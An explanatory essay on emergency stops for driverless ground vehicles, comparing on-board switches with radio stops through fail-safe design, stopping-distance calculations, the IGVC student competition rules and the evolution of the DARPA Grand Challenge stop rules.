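# Emergency stops for autonomous ground vehicles: on-board switches, radio stops, and why rules ask for both

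## What an emergency stop on a driverless vehicle must do

An emergency stop, or e-stop, is a control used only to halt a machine when something goes wrong and keep it halted. A familiar example is the red mushroom-shaped button beside a factory conveyor. Driverless ground vehicles often have two kinds. An on-board stop switch is a push-button or similar control on the body of the vehicle, for anyone within reach. A radio stop lets a person stop the vehicle from a distance by pressing a button on a transmitter, and a receiver on the vehicle passes the command on. Organizers of robot-vehicle competitions and field trials tend to require both, often without giving a reason in their rules.

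In an ordinary car, the driver is responsible for stopping in an emergency. *Autonomous Electric Race Car Design* (2017) describes a self-driving car that kept a person at the wheel, who could brake or steer against the computer at any moment. A button next to the seat cut power to every actuator (the motors that work the car's controls). Without a person on board, nobody can use the pedal, the wheel or the button. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) explain the difficulty using ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. It grades a hazard partly by controllability, roughly whether someone in the vehicle could still avert the harm, and a fully autonomous vehicle may have none. They also ask how much credit a designer can claim for a "big red button".

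### Keeping the stop away from the driving software

The driving software routinely stops the vehicle for obstacles, but people use an emergency stop mostly when that software has gone wrong. A frozen program will not act on a stop command. A program that is still running can also fail. If its map of the surroundings is wrong, it can drive the vehicle into a fence without reporting an error.

Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, built a scaled-down platform for a remotely driven wheelchair around two computers for this reason. The main computer runs a general-purpose operating system, a network connection, a web service and four media processes, and it can crash or hang while still appearing to be on. The other controls stopping. It is a microcontroller, a small chip that runs one loop and has no file system or network connection. They acknowledge that the separation is partial.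 On their prototype, the two computers share power and wiring, and the emergency button sends a request to the microcontroller instead of cutting the drive power itself. If the microcontroller freezes with its output still on, pressing the button has no effect.

A stop that works through separate hardware avoids this problem. ZeloS, a research vehicle for automated driving, has a software watchdog that orders every drive module to halt if an expected message fails to arrive. According to *ZeloS* (2025), an independent system can also take the torque off the wheels when triggered by either a certified radio stop or a switch on the vehicle. *AutoRally* (2018) describes a small robot racer with a software stop, which an operator sends over Wi-Fi, and a radio-controlled relay that breaks the throttle signal. The paper still reports that the racer lacks a true emergency stop, because equipment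 to disconnect the actuators' power did not fit its limits on size, cost and electrical load. The Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition (IGVC), a student contest in Michigan, requires hardware-based stops that are not under software control (*Official Competition Details, Rules and Format*, 2025).

A second computer can also help, as long as it is separate. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* (unmanned ground vehicles) describes a safety monitor that shares nothing with the vehicle's other systems. It slows or halts the vehicle when the vehicle breaks a rule, such as a minimum distance from people. The monitor can enforce only rules that somebody thought of beforehand, while a person with a button can react to situations the rules don't cover.

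### From a person's eyes to the brakes

The first edition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard on emergency stops for machinery, *Safety of machinery* (1996), includes a diagram that starts when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary, before anyone touches a button. On a driverless vehicle, this step can easily be the weakest, because someone has to be watching with the vehicle in view and has to recognise that a swerve is a fault and not a deliberate move around a rock.

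Then the person has to decide and press. The current text, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), asks designers to make this easy. A single action must start the stop, and nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing. It also helps if the person has nothing else to do. Clearpath Robotics sells a large off-road robot called Warthog, and the company's *Driving Warthog* recommends two people whenever someone drives it by remote control, one at the controls and the other holding the radio stop.

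After someone presses the stop, the signal has to reach the vehicle's stop circuit. An on-board switch sends it along a wire. With a radio stop, a transmitter with a charged battery has to send the signal across whatever lies in between to a receiver that can distinguish it from noise. The stop circuit, made up of relays (electrically operated switches), wiring and actuators, then has to cut power and apply the brakes. Finally, the brakes have to bring the vehicle to a standstill on whatever surface it is on.

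An on-board switch doesn't need the transmitter, its battery, the radio path or the receiver, but it still depends on the rest of this chain. Warthog has a button on each of its four corners as well as the radio stop, and all five work by cutting power to the motors, so a fault at that point would presumably disable them all. Unlike the radio stop, an on-board switch also requires someone to be next to the vehicle. A fit person can catch up with a vehicle moving at 5 mph, the pace of a slow jog, and press the button, but no one can do that at 40 mph.

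### How a stop should behave when something breaks

A design is fail-safe if a broken wire, a dead battery or a lost signal produces a stop. The parking brakes of a heavy lorry are fail-safe because air pressure holds them off against strong springs, which put them on if the air leaks out. For machines that workers halt by pulling a rope, the 1996 ISO text requires that a snapped rope also cause a stop. Digital Habitat's *Drive System Safety*, a page of notes from a small robot project, says the robot should stop if you rip out the wires to the emergency switch.

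A vehicle does not necessarily stop when a control signal fails. *OpenPodcar* (Camara, Waltham and colleagues, 2022) describes a mobility scooter converted into a research vehicle. Its speed controller read a voltage between 0 and 5 volts, with the middle of the range meaning "stand still" and 0 meaning full speed in reverse. A failed component that let the signal drop to zero would therefore command full speed in reverse. To guard against this, the team added a wired handle that an experimenter has to keep pressing. While the handle is pressed, a relay passes battery power to the other systems. The relay cuts that power if its signal disappears for any reason, including a fault in the safety equipment.

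Radio makes this harder, because silence on a radio channel can mean that all is well or that the transmitter is dead. The usual remedy is a keepalive, or heartbeat, a message that repeats at short intervals to show that the link works. *HALO* (2025), which covers the programs inside an autonomous race car, describes a timer that keeps comparing the present time with the time of the last heartbeat and stops the car if the gap exceeds a threshold. For a radio stop, the same test detects loss of link, the state in which the vehicle no longer receives valid messages from the transmitter. On the tracked rescue robot in *Athena* (2026), the stop engages if no data arrives for 300 milliseconds on any of three radio connections. Two of these carry 20 messages a second, so about six in a row have to go missing.

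A vehicle that stops whenever it detects a fault or loses the radio signal will sometimes make a false stop, halting when there is no danger. Designers have to choose how long the signal can be lost before the vehicle stops. A longer delay makes brief interference less likely to stop the vehicle, but it also lets the vehicle keep moving for longer after the link has failed.

An emergency stop should latch, meaning that the vehicle stays stopped until someone deliberately resets it. Warthog's buttons, for example, stay in until someone twists them. ISO adds that the reset must not by itself start the machine moving again. The return of a lost radio link should not restart the vehicle either. Chandra and colleagues specify that motion stays blocked until the operator has opened a new session and has released and pressed the hold-to-drive control again.

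Some stops should be temporary. In pause mode, the vehicle stops but keeps its power on and can resume. Disable mode shuts down propulsion, and someone has to go to the vehicle to undo it. The US defence research agency DARPA used both modes for its 2004 desert race. DARPA's *Rules* call pause mode "normal" and reserve disable mode for a vehicle that the judges have disqualified or whose normal stop has failed.

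### Cutting power and applying brakes

Cutting a vehicle's drive power is different from applying its brakes, though the two are easy to confuse on flat ground at low speed. If a slow robot loses drive power on a level car park, friction will stop it within a few metres, but on a slope it may not stop at all.

The IGVC course has ramps with gradients of up to 15%. On a 15% slope, a freely rolling vehicle accelerates downhill at about 1.5 m/s². If nothing else holds it, a robot descending at 5 mph when its power is cut will reach nearly 15 mph in three seconds. A robot climbing at that speed will coast for about a second and a half and then roll backwards, towards anyone who has just pressed a button on its rear. Stiff gearing and tyre friction will reduce these figures, and on some robots the gearbox alone happens to hold the wheels. But a rule that required only cutting the power would also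 allow robots whose gearboxes cannot hold them.

The stop circuit must cut power to the motor and apply the brakes. If it only applies the brakes while the software still commands full throttle, the motor pushes against them for as long as it has power, and on a descent the brakes must work against both the motor and gravity.

Many brakes on robot vehicles run on electricity, so a stop that cuts all power can disable them. ISO accordingly notes that braking devices may have to keep operating during an emergency stop. Its standard allows two categories of emergency stop, according to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a standards distributor's summary of the 2006 edition. A category 0 stop removes power at once, with braking as required. A category 1 stop uses the power to bring the machine to a controlled halt and only then removes it. Digital Habitat warns that a machine in motion will stop in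 an uncontrolled way under category 0.

Mechanical brakes that need no power can still stop the vehicle when power is lost. Team Caltech's entry in DARPA's race used an electric actuator to pull the brake pedal, with a gas spring mounted alongside. According to the team's *Technical Paper* (2003), the spring applies enough force to stop the vehicle quickly if the actuator loses power in a hard stop.

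### How far the vehicle travels

The whole chain comes down to one sum:

distance = speed × total delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The first term is the distance the vehicle travels before the brakes act, while someone notices a problem, decides to stop the vehicle and presses the button, and while the signal and stop circuit respond. The second is the distance it travels while braking. This example assumes a total delay of 1.5 seconds and a steady deceleration of 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. These values don't come from any particular vehicle. Loose gravel would lower the deceleration, and a distracted operator would lengthen the delay.

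| Speed | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph (17.9 m/s) | 26.8 m | 32.0 m | about 59 m |
| 5 mph (2.2 m/s) | 3.4 m | 0.5 m | about 3.9 m |

Stopping from 40 mph takes about fifteen times the distance of stopping from 5 mph. At 5 mph, the vehicle covers nearly nine-tenths of its stopping distance before the brakes act, so better brakes would hardly shorten the stop, but a more alert person would shorten it considerably. At 40 mph, the distances covered before and during braking are similar. On a 15% descent, gravity would reduce the net deceleration to about 3.5 m/s², and the stopping distance from 40 mph would grow from 59 m to about 72 m.

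Electronics need not add much to the delay. On the electric race car, a computer command triggered the emergency brake in under 20 milliseconds, or about 36 cm of travel at 40 mph. Timeouts add more delay. *Athena*'s 300-millisecond timeout would allow about 5 m of travel at that speed. The wheelchair design of Chandra and colleagues waits 500 milliseconds after the last valid message before putting the drive in neutral, and another second before applying the brake. That may suit a slow indoor wheelchair, but a desert racer at 40 mph would travel almost 27 m before braking began.

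### If the radio stop is the only one

Suppose a vehicle has a radio-only stop, meaning that the transmitter gives people their only way to halt it. What can go wrong?

A radio stop can fail because of a flat battery, a hill in the way or interference. With a keepalive, most of these failures stop the vehicle once the timeout has run, provided that the receiver and the stop circuit respond correctly to the loss of signal. A keepalive does not help if the operator looks away or loses sight of the vehicle behind a rise, because the link still works and the vehicle keeps going. If the vehicle has only a radio stop, someone a metre away who can see what is wrong has no switch to press.

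An on-board switch lets someone near the vehicle stop it even when the transmitter is missing or in the wrong hands. The switch quickly becomes less useful as speed rises, since few people will run towards a two-tonne vehicle that is behaving strangely. It also does not protect against a fault in the stop circuit or brakes that it shares with the radio stop. How much an organiser loses by omitting the switch therefore depends on how fast the vehicles go, who stands near them, and how they have actually misbehaved.

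## The student Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition and its two hardware stops

The Intelligent Ground Vehicle Competition (IGVC) runs small, slow robots on a marked course with people close by. IGVC scheduled its 33rd edition for 29 May to 1 June 2026 in Rochester, Michigan. DeHaan (2026), in *GVSC fosters next-generation robotics innovators at 33rd annual IGVC*, reports that 33 teams from six countries took part and that a US Army research centre helps to shape the rules around military needs. In the AutoNav event, a robot has six minutes to drive itself round a course of about 500 feet, staying between white lines and avoiding construction barrels. Self Drive uses the same class of robot for road manoeuvres such as parking and stopping at signs. The host, Oakland University (2026), held both events in a car park and let the public in free.

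The robots are three to seven feet long and two to four feet wide, and each carries a 20-pound block. Nobody may steer them by remote control during a run. Hardware must limit their speed to 5 mph, and gearing can be enough to do this. *Rock-E* (Scott, Kruse and colleagues, 2024) describes a 57-kilogram robot from Western Illinois University whose motors turn its 12-inch wheels at 120 revolutions per minute, which gives 4.28 mph on the flat, whatever the software commands. Teams may not change the speed-control hardware after qualifying, and a run faster than the qualifying speed does not count.

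The stop rules depend heavily on this limit. IGVC also ran a class for street-legal electric cars for several years, but suspended it in 2025. *A-REX* (Montagnoli, Tyson and colleagues, 2022) describes one such car from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that could reach 25 mph, though software limited it to 5 mph. If that software failed at full throttle, the car would need about 29 metres to stop instead of about 4, assuming the same delay and braking as earlier.

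### The two required stops

The on-board switch must be a red push-to-stop button at least one inch across, placed at the centre of the vehicle's rear, between two and four feet above the ground. People must be able to spot it easily and press it safely, "even if the vehicle is moving". The radio stop must work from at least 100 feet away. Both stops must be "hardware based and not controlled through software" and bring the vehicle to a "quick and complete stop".

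The 2017 and 2020 IGVC rules contain the same two paragraphs on hardware stops, apart from the names of the events, although the course has changed.

| | 2017 and 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Button size and position | 1 inch or more, centre rear, 2 to 4 feet high | same |
| Minimum radio range | 100 feet | same |
| Holder of the transmitter during runs | judges | same |
| AutoNav surface | grass | asphalt |
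| AutoNav course length | about 600 feet | about 500 feet |
| Area containing the course | 100 by 200 feet | 120 by 100 feet |

IGVC does not explain why it chose 100 feet. The figure is older than the present course, so it cannot have come from that course's size. On the 2017 and 2020 courses, a judge at the exact center would have been about 112 feet from each corner, slightly beyond the range the rules guarantee. On the 2026 course, that distance is about 78 feet. Opposite corners are still 156 feet apart, so a judge who stays at the edge depends on the team having built in more than the minimum range.

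A vehicle at 5 mph moves 7.3 feet per second. If a robot starts beside the judge and drives directly away at that speed, the judge has about 13.6 seconds before it passes the guaranteed range of 100 feet, or longer if the judge walks after it. If it is already 80 feet away when it goes wrong, a judge who stands still has 2.7 seconds, which is enough for someone who is watching with a thumb on the button.

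Stopping distance is usually a tighter limit than range. At 5 mph the robot takes about 4 metres (nearly 13 feet) to stop, and the lane can be as narrow as 10 feet. If the robot swerves sharply and the judge takes a second and a half to react, it will often stop outside the lines.

### What the judges do with the transmitter

Before a run, the team has a minute at the starting line to prepare the robot and show the judges which buttons start and stop it. A judge then starts the robot with a single touch and carries the radio stop. IGVC's examples of an acceptable start include "lifting the e-stop up". Starting the robot this way conflicts with the ISO principle that releasing an emergency stop must not by itself set a machine moving.

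In AutoNav, judges also use the radio stop to end an attempt when a robot leaves the course, knocks over a barrel, drops its block, obstructs the course for more than a minute or runs out of time. Once a robot has started, its attempt ends only when it finishes or when a judge or the team stops it. In 2026, according to DeHaan, only Tennessee Tech's robot completed the full AutoNav course, so under the rules every other attempt that started ended in an emergency stop. Such frequent use would soon reveal a radio stop that did not work.

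It also requires fine judgement. On its first successful run, the Tennessee Tech robot began to veer at the last obstacle and hit the edge of the ramp, but nobody stopped it, and it recovered and finished. A more cautious judge could have stopped that run, which was one of the two completed at the event. However, a judge who always waits for a robot to recover will sometimes wait too long.

Students can also stop their own robot, but doing so lowers their score. A robot that doesn't finish is ranked by distance, and a stop by the team takes off ten feet, as does a crash. A stop at the judge's discretion takes off nothing. A student who halts the robot just short of a barrel therefore loses as much as one who lets it hit, and would score better if the judge stopped it instead. ISO wants nobody to have to weigh the consequences before pressing a stop, but this scoring gives students a reason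 to do so. At 5 mph, with plastic barrels, the harm is probably small.

### What qualification tests

Every robot has to pass qualification before it can compete. The judges measure the height and position of the stop button, then put the robot in autonomous mode, press the button, and check that the radio stop works at 100 feet. Teams that fail can fix their robot and try again without penalty. Robots entered for Self Drive go through the same checks.

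Testing in autonomous mode is the right choice, since a stop that works only under joystick control would be useless in a run. But the rules require only that the stop be "quick" and give judges no stopping distance to measure against. They are much stricter about the driving software, which in one Self Drive test must halt the robot between five and seven feet from a mannequin and loses points for stopping closer. The checks also don't include switching off the transmitter to see whether the robot stops, or pressing the button on a ramp.

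The design report fills part of this gap. In it, each team must describe both stops and name at least two safety requirements, with a target and a measured value for each. A team could choose its stopping distance as one of these, but it doesn't have to. The safety section is worth 100 of the report's 1,400 points.

### Reaching a button on a moving robot

IGVC does not explain why the button goes at the centre of the rear. The likely reason is that a person following the robot can match its speed, which keeps the button still relative to their hand. If they stumble, the robot drives away from them. Only one student may be on the course during a run, and a student who stays a step or two behind can press the button in about a second.

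Reaching the button takes much longer from further back. Someone who starts 20 feet behind a robot moving at 5 mph and runs at 8 mph needs about four and a half seconds to catch it, and the robot covers another 33 feet in that time. Someone walking at 3 mph never catches it. So the button is useful to someone already close behind the robot.

A person in the robot's path is the worst placed to use the on-board button, which is at the rear of a machine up to seven feet long. They would have to step aside, let the robot pass, which takes a little under a second, and reach for a target that may be only an inch wide and two feet in from the side. By then they would already be out of the robot's way. If they cannot move aside because they have fallen or are looking elsewhere, the button helps them only if someone else presses it. The judge with the radio stop can help without entering the robot's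 path, which is the best argument for requiring both stops.

The robot also does not always drive forward. One Self Drive test has it reverse out of a parking space, which puts anyone standing behind it in its path. Rock-E has three ultrasonic sensors covering its rear blind spot, and its computer stops it from reversing when they detect something too close. That protection depends on the same computer whose failure might be the reason someone needs the button. When Rock-E gets stuck, it first waits and then, if there is room, spins to look around, which moves the button at the rear in a circle.

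More buttons would help. The Embry-Riddle car had five, including one between the seats, and Clearpath's Warthog has one on each corner. IGVC's rules don't forbid a second button at the front, but on a robot two feet wide it would encourage people to stand in the robot's path. A fixed position also lets a judge find the button on an unfamiliar robot.

### What "not controlled through software" rules out

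The simplest wireless stop for a student team would be a button on a laptop screen that sends a message to the robot's main computer. This would fail whenever that computer hung, so the hardware rule excludes it as a team's only stop but allows a software stop as an extra. Sooner Competitive Robotics (2025), the University of Oklahoma's team, built a robot whose drive motors receive power only when the radio, physical and software stops are all inactive, so a crashed program cannot override the radio or physical stop.

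The rule is less clear about small chips. A relay that cuts the motor current is plainly hardware, but on a cheap robot the signal that opens it may come from a program. A robot from Millersville University shows the problem.

### A $928 robot: button in the battery line, radio through the navigator

Troop, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *N.A.G.L.F.A.R.E*, set out to build a competitive robot for under $1,000 and spent $927.89. The robot's 3D-printed body was too low to hold the emergency stop button high enough, so they added a tower two feet nine inches tall, which also holds the radio receiver and the warning light.

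The button cost $3.75 and cuts power without relying on software. Pushing it opens two contacts, one in the positive battery wire and one in the negative, so the whole robot loses power, including its computer and sensors. Either contact alone can break the circuit, so the stop still works if the other sticks.

The radio stop uses a longer chain of parts, starting with a $31 six-channel hobby controller of the kind used to fly model aircraft. For each button, the receiver produces a train of electrical pulses, short for off and long for on. A Teensy, a small microcontroller board, measures the pulses. If two latching buttons are on and a third, spring-loaded button is not pressed, the Teensy switches on a relay, which closes two contactors (heavy-duty switches) in the motors' supply. Pressing the third button makes the Teensy switch off the relay, which opens the contactors and cuts power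 to the motors but not the electronics.

But the program on the Teensy that checks the stop buttons also navigates. About 50 times a second, it reads the six distance sensors and the camera, works out where to go, steers, and checks the buttons. Troop and colleagues write that any failure in the safety system will immobilise the robot. A dead Teensy or a broken wire to the relay would do so, because the contactors need power to stay closed. If the program hung with the relay switched on, however, the contactors would stay closed and the judge's button would do nothing until something reset the chip, though the rear button would still work.

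Under a strict reading, this radio stop breaks the rule because software decides whether the relay opens. Qualification would probably not reveal this, because a robot whose software is working stops when a judge presses the button, just as it would with a separate circuit. To find the problem, someone would have to read the wiring description or freeze the program on purpose.

The transmitter is also the robot's remote control, with a switch that gives its joysticks control of the motors, so the judge carries a device that can drive the robot as well as stop it. In a security review, the team considered how a rival might disrupt their software. They noted that neither the Teensy nor the camera has any wireless connection of its own, and named the radio stop as the one weak point they could not remove. They accepted it because they put safety first and the rules required a radio stop anyway.

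### Rock-E: a bought radio stop in the motor circuit

Rock-E has a 40-millimetre red button, well above the one-inch minimum, and a wireless stop made by Kar-Tech with a stated range of 600 feet. The transmitter stays in constant contact with a base unit on the robot. The base unit shuts down the motor circuit when someone presses the stop or when the connection breaks for any reason, such as the robot going out of range. The laptop that plans Rock-E's route is not involved, so it cannot block the stop if it freezes. Stopping on a lost signal is more than the rules require.

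Scott and colleagues also used separate batteries for the motors (24 volts) and the electronics (12 volts), mainly to keep electrical noise from the motors out of the sensors. The separation also suits the emergency stop, because the motors can lose all power while the computers keep running and recording.

A commercial unit like this almost certainly runs a program as well, since a chip has to detect the lost signal. Taken literally, "not controlled through software" would therefore rule out most modern radio stops that detect a lost link. A more workable reading is that the software driving the robot must play no part in whether it stops. Rock-E's radio stop meets that test and N.A.G.L.F.A.R.E.'s does not, although both end in a relay or its equivalent.

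### Stopping without a brake

Both robots stop by cutting power to the motors. N.A.G.L.F.A.R.E.'s parts list includes even bolts and wire ends, but no brake. Its designers consider it a benefit that people can push the robot while its motors are disconnected. The robot will roll to a halt within a short distance on a flat car park, but a robot that is easy to push is also liable to roll back on the ramp.

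The Embry-Riddle car weighed 748 kilograms before the team added its equipment, and the emergency brake from previous years had not met the competition's requirements. Montagnoli and colleagues therefore rebuilt the parking brake so that a spring pulls it on and an electromagnet holds it off. Pressing any button, or losing power, releases the magnet and lets the spring apply the brake. In tests, the brake stopped the car from 5 mph within 10 feet, and it could hold the car on a 12.5% slope.

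## The DARPA Grand Challenge stop rules, from first draft to race

At IGVC, a judge in a car park can operate the radio stop because the robots are slow and never go far. DARPA planned a race of fast vehicles that would soon be out of sight unless someone followed them. In late 2002 it announced the Grand Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles over about 300 miles of road and rough desert track between Los Angeles and Las Vegas. The fastest vehicle to finish within a time limit would win $1 million. Congress had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and DARPA hoped the prize would attract people who had never worked on the problem. It set no limit on a vehicle's size, weight or engine power.

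By race day, 13 March 2004, the course had shrunk to 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists 15 vehicles that qualified, the best of which covered 7.4 miles. The rules had also changed, and the *Public document archive* of Team Overbot, an entrant from Redwood City, California, preserves four versions. They date from late 2002, 14 February 2003, 24 February 2003 (just after a conference for would-be entrants) and 1 April 2003, the last of which the team labelled "final", in quotation marks.

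### Both stops from the first draft

DARPA required both an on-board switch and a radio stop from the beginning. The late-2002 version of the rules, *Administrative Details*, required every vehicle to carry "both an easily accessible manual and a wireless (RF) remote emergency" stop.

People had to be able to press the on-board switch safely "even if the vehicle is moving". IGVC uses the same words for the button on its student robots. One organiser may have borrowed them from the other, or both from an older source. The requirement makes sense for a 5 mph robot, but the late-2002 version set no top speed. Taken literally, it required a button that someone on foot could safely press on a desert racer at full speed.

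The radio stop had to keep a continuous link with the competing vehicle and halt it if communication failed. The transmitter travelled in a chase vehicle, which carried a driver, a team member and a judge and had to keep the competing vehicle in its line of sight throughout. DARPA gave no reason for the chase vehicle, but one crew probably had no other way to keep watch over 300 miles.

DARPA's *Administrative Details* of 14 February 2003 barely changed the stop requirements. The chase vehicle became a "safety vehicle" with a minimum crew of two instead of three, and the route shortened to about 250 miles. In late 2002, DARPA had promised to clear the course of other motor vehicles. By 14 February it promised only to try, and ten days later it warned that it could not guarantee a route free of traffic, obstacles or people. This increased the need for a way to stop the autonomous vehicles.

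### A crew that follows and watches

On 24 February DARPA rewrote the stop rules at much greater length. An average person "standing anywhere around the vehicle" now had to be able to see and reach at least one on-board switch and its label. On a lorry, IGVC's single button at the centre of the rear would not meet this requirement. The operating instructions had to be in English and Spanish.

Each team had to supply the radio stop and a safety vehicle, which carried at least one team member as operator and a DARPA field judge. Teams could propose an aircraft as the safety vehicle. A ground vehicle had to meet the safety standards of an off-road racing body, and it could not run ahead of the autonomous vehicle for more than a minute at a time, to keep the autonomous vehicle from simply following it.

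The stop control had to be immediately available to everyone in the safety vehicle. This let a judge who saw trouble press it without first persuading the team member, who had a strong reason not to. A stop to prevent "undesired behavior", for which DARPA's example was driving off a bridge, disqualified the vehicle and ended the team's chance of $1 million. A stop for a hazard that was not the vehicle's fault carried no penalty, because the judges took the lost time off the clock.

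The vehicle had to stop automatically if its radio link failed, and it had to be able to restart itself when the link came back. This conflicts with the principle that the return of a lost link should not set a vehicle moving, but it suited a long race. Team members who touched their own vehicle after the start faced disqualification, so if every lost signal had needed a reset by hand, one patch of bad reception could have ended a run. The drawback was that anyone who walked up to a stopped vehicle could not tell whether its link was about to return.

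DARPA also stated that it was setting no required range for the radio stop, whereas IGVC requires 100 feet. DARPA's choice was reasonable because its vehicles had to stop automatically when they lost the signal, so a short-range transmitter would cause false stops but would not let a vehicle run away. DARPA kept the clock running whenever the link dropped, so teams lost time to false stops and had an incentive to buy a better radio. IGVC has more need of a stated range because its rules do not require a robot to stop when it loses the signal.

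### Three seconds out of sight

The 24 February draft also required the radio stop to halt the racer if the safety vehicle's crew lost sight of it for more than three seconds.

At 40 mph a vehicle covers about 54 metres (176 feet) in three seconds. If it then brakes automatically and needs the 32 metres from the earlier example to stop, it comes to rest about 86 metres from where the crew last saw it. If someone has to count to three, decide and press, the extra second and a half brings the total to about 112 metres. A heading error of only two degrees would carry the vehicle nearly two metres sideways in the first 54 metres, and DARPA said in April that the route might be as narrow as ten feet (about three metres).

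A speed of 40 mph was not extreme for this draft. DARPA had set a winning time of under six hours, and covering a 250-mile route in six hours requires an average of about 42 mph. Any vehicle on course for the prize would have spent long stretches going faster than that.

DARPA did not specify how a radio stop should detect that nobody could see the vehicle. Loss of signal is a poor indicator, because dust can hide a vehicle completely without weakening a radio signal much, and the signal can drop while the vehicle is in plain view. A team could have relied on a crew member to press the button, or built a link that used light, which dust would also interrupt. As a second safeguard that depended only on people, the rules required any field judge who lost sight of the vehicle and could not regain it at once to order a stop.

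The safety vehicle had to stay behind the racer on unpaved tracks, and DARPA had warned entrants to expect dust. Because of the dust, a crew that applied the three-second limit strictly might have stopped its own vehicle repeatedly, with the clock running each time. DARPA dropped the limit five weeks later. It said the new version reflected feedback from many potential entrants, but did not explain this particular change.

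### April 2003: DARPA takes over the transmitter

On 1 April DARPA told teams that they no longer needed to develop a radio stop or provide a safety vehicle. DARPA would lend each team a controller and a receiver to install and test. Its own judges would follow the vehicles, and it would command every stop during the race. Team members could no longer ride in the safety vehicles.

| | Late 2002 and 14 Feb 2003 | 24 Feb 2003 | 1 April 2003 |
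|---|---|---|---|
| On-board switch | required, "easily accessible" | required, within reach from anywhere around the vehicle | same |
| Speed at which pressing it must be safe | moving, no speed given | moving, no speed given | walking pace |
| Supplier of the radio stop | team | team | DARPA |
| People with the transmitter | team and judge | team and judge | DARPA judges |
| Vehicle out of sight | time lost counts against the team | must stop after three seconds; time lost counts | judge may stop it; DARPA credits the time |
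| Time lost to a dropped link | counts against the team | counts against the team | DARPA credits the time |
| Time limit for the prize | not yet set | under 6 hours | 10 hours |

The change took control of the stop away from people with a stake in the result. It also gave every judge the same control to learn, whereas under the February draft each team would have built its own radio. But a design fault in DARPA's unit would now affect every team at once. DARPA also took responsibility for false stops and credited teams with any time they lost to a dropped link.

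The April version drops the sentence that required vehicles to stop when the link fails. The judging rules still cover stops after a lost link, so DARPA seems to have moved that function into its own equipment. Teams also had to remove any remote-control system before the start. The transmitter that stopped the student robot N.A.G.L.F.A.R.E. could also drive it, but a DARPA judge would hold a device that could only stop a vehicle or let it run.

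### Normal mode and disable mode

DARPA's receiver had two on/off outputs, and each team had to connect both. One triggered normal mode, DARPA's name for pause mode, and left the stopping to the vehicle's own computers. The other triggered disable mode, which had to guarantee a complete shutdown by cutting, for example, the fuel pump or the main electrical supply. DARPA preferred that disable mode latch, and teams could fit a switch on the vehicle to unlatch it.

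If the driving program froze, the judge would have to use the disable output. Only disable mode is an emergency stop in the ISO sense. DARPA intended to use normal mode to start the race, to hold vehicles for 15 minutes at a checkpoint and to keep them waiting behind a broken-down competitor.

That routine use improved safety, because a fault in the receiver or the normal wiring would probably show up early. DARPA expected to use the disable output only on a disqualified vehicle, so a broken wire there could go unnoticed until the output was needed. DARPA therefore made each team demonstrate both modes at the qualifying inspection the day before the race.

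With two modes, a judge also has to choose between them. If the judge tries normal mode first and waits a second to see whether it works, a vehicle at 40 mph travels another 18 metres. The rules did not require the judge to try normal mode first with a vehicle heading for people. Any stop to prevent undesired behaviour meant disqualification, and disqualification was a ground for disable mode, so the judge could use disable mode immediately.

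The April version also required flashing lights and a horn that sounded at 119 decibels ten feet in front of the vehicle. Both had to run for at least five seconds before the vehicle moved and shut off once it had halted after either kind of emergency stop. Someone approaching a stopped vehicle therefore could not tell from its horn and lights whether a judge had disabled it for good or had only paused it and might release it at any moment.

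### A switch for someone on foot

In April DARPA kept the requirement that a person standing anywhere around the vehicle could reach an on-board switch, but the switch now had to put the vehicle into disable mode. It also had to be safe to press when the vehicle was "moving at a walking pace", while earlier versions had said only that the vehicle was moving.

The walking-pace limit makes the requirement achievable because, with the same assumed braking, a vehicle moving at 3 mph stops within about 20 centimetres once the brakes are on. The limit also meant DARPA's on-board switch covered a smaller range of speeds than IGVC's, although DARPA's vehicles were many times faster.

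Because the rules did not limit vehicle size, a vehicle could need several buttons to put one within reach from every side. Team Overbot's *Technical paper required by the rules of the DARPA Grand Challenge Competition* (2003) proposed three for a three-metre-long off-road vehicle, one on each side and one at the rear. Someone directly in front would have had to step to the side to reach a button, which would also have taken them out of the vehicle's path. DARPA raised no objection and marked the team's stop section as accepted in September 2003.

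### From the April rules to the races

DARPA continued to revise the rules. The Register (2004) reported complaints that it had changed them late in 2003, when a large number of entries led it to cut the field to about 25 teams. The loan of stop equipment remained in place through these changes. In November 2003, DARPA's page for participants (DARPA, 2003) showed the receiver and transmitter and offered a manual for them. Team Overbot also recorded updated rules from DARPA dated 5 January 2004.

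At the race, a DARPA control vehicle accompanied each entry, as the late-2002 draft had planned, but no team member held the transmitter. The Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency that closed public land for the event, announced that all vehicles would be under DARPA's control. That promise would have been difficult to make if each of the 15 teams had operated its own radio stop. DARPA paused one entry six miles out so that a recovery truck could get past, and the vehicle then could not get moving again because of a football-sized rock.

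In August 2004, DARPA (2004) published preliminary rules for the second race, held in October 2005, and asked for public comments over the following month. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) describes much the same radio arrangement. DARPA gave teams in the qualifying rounds government-owned stop units that it had bought for 2004 and refurbished. It also leased 30 pickup trucks as control vehicles. A control vehicle's crew or the command centre could have the autonomous vehicle stopped if they thought a situation was becoming dangerous. Speed limits ran from 10 mph on the difficult sections to 40 mph on a dry lake bed, the figure used in the three-second calculation above.

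Normal mode had its longest test in that race. At sunset, about 80 miles into the course, DARPA halted TerraMax, a very large truck from Oshkosh, Wisconsin, to protect the crew following it. The truck stood in the desert overnight in autonomous mode with its engine running and resumed at sunrise on command. A paused vehicle can remain ready to drive for many hours, and anyone standing beside it depends on the person holding the transmitter to keep it stopped.

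### Why radio alone would not do

DARPA wrote in its 2006 report that the radio stop units let its staff start and stop vehicles "from a safe distance". It did not explain, in the four rule versions or in its reports on the two races, why a vehicle with a radio stop also needed an on-board switch. In two rounds of comments on Team Overbot's design, DARPA's only question about the stops was how long the vehicle would take to move off again after a normal-mode stop. If DARPA explained the pairing to entrants at all, it most likely did so in the November 2003 manual or in the answers to questions that it sent out later that month.

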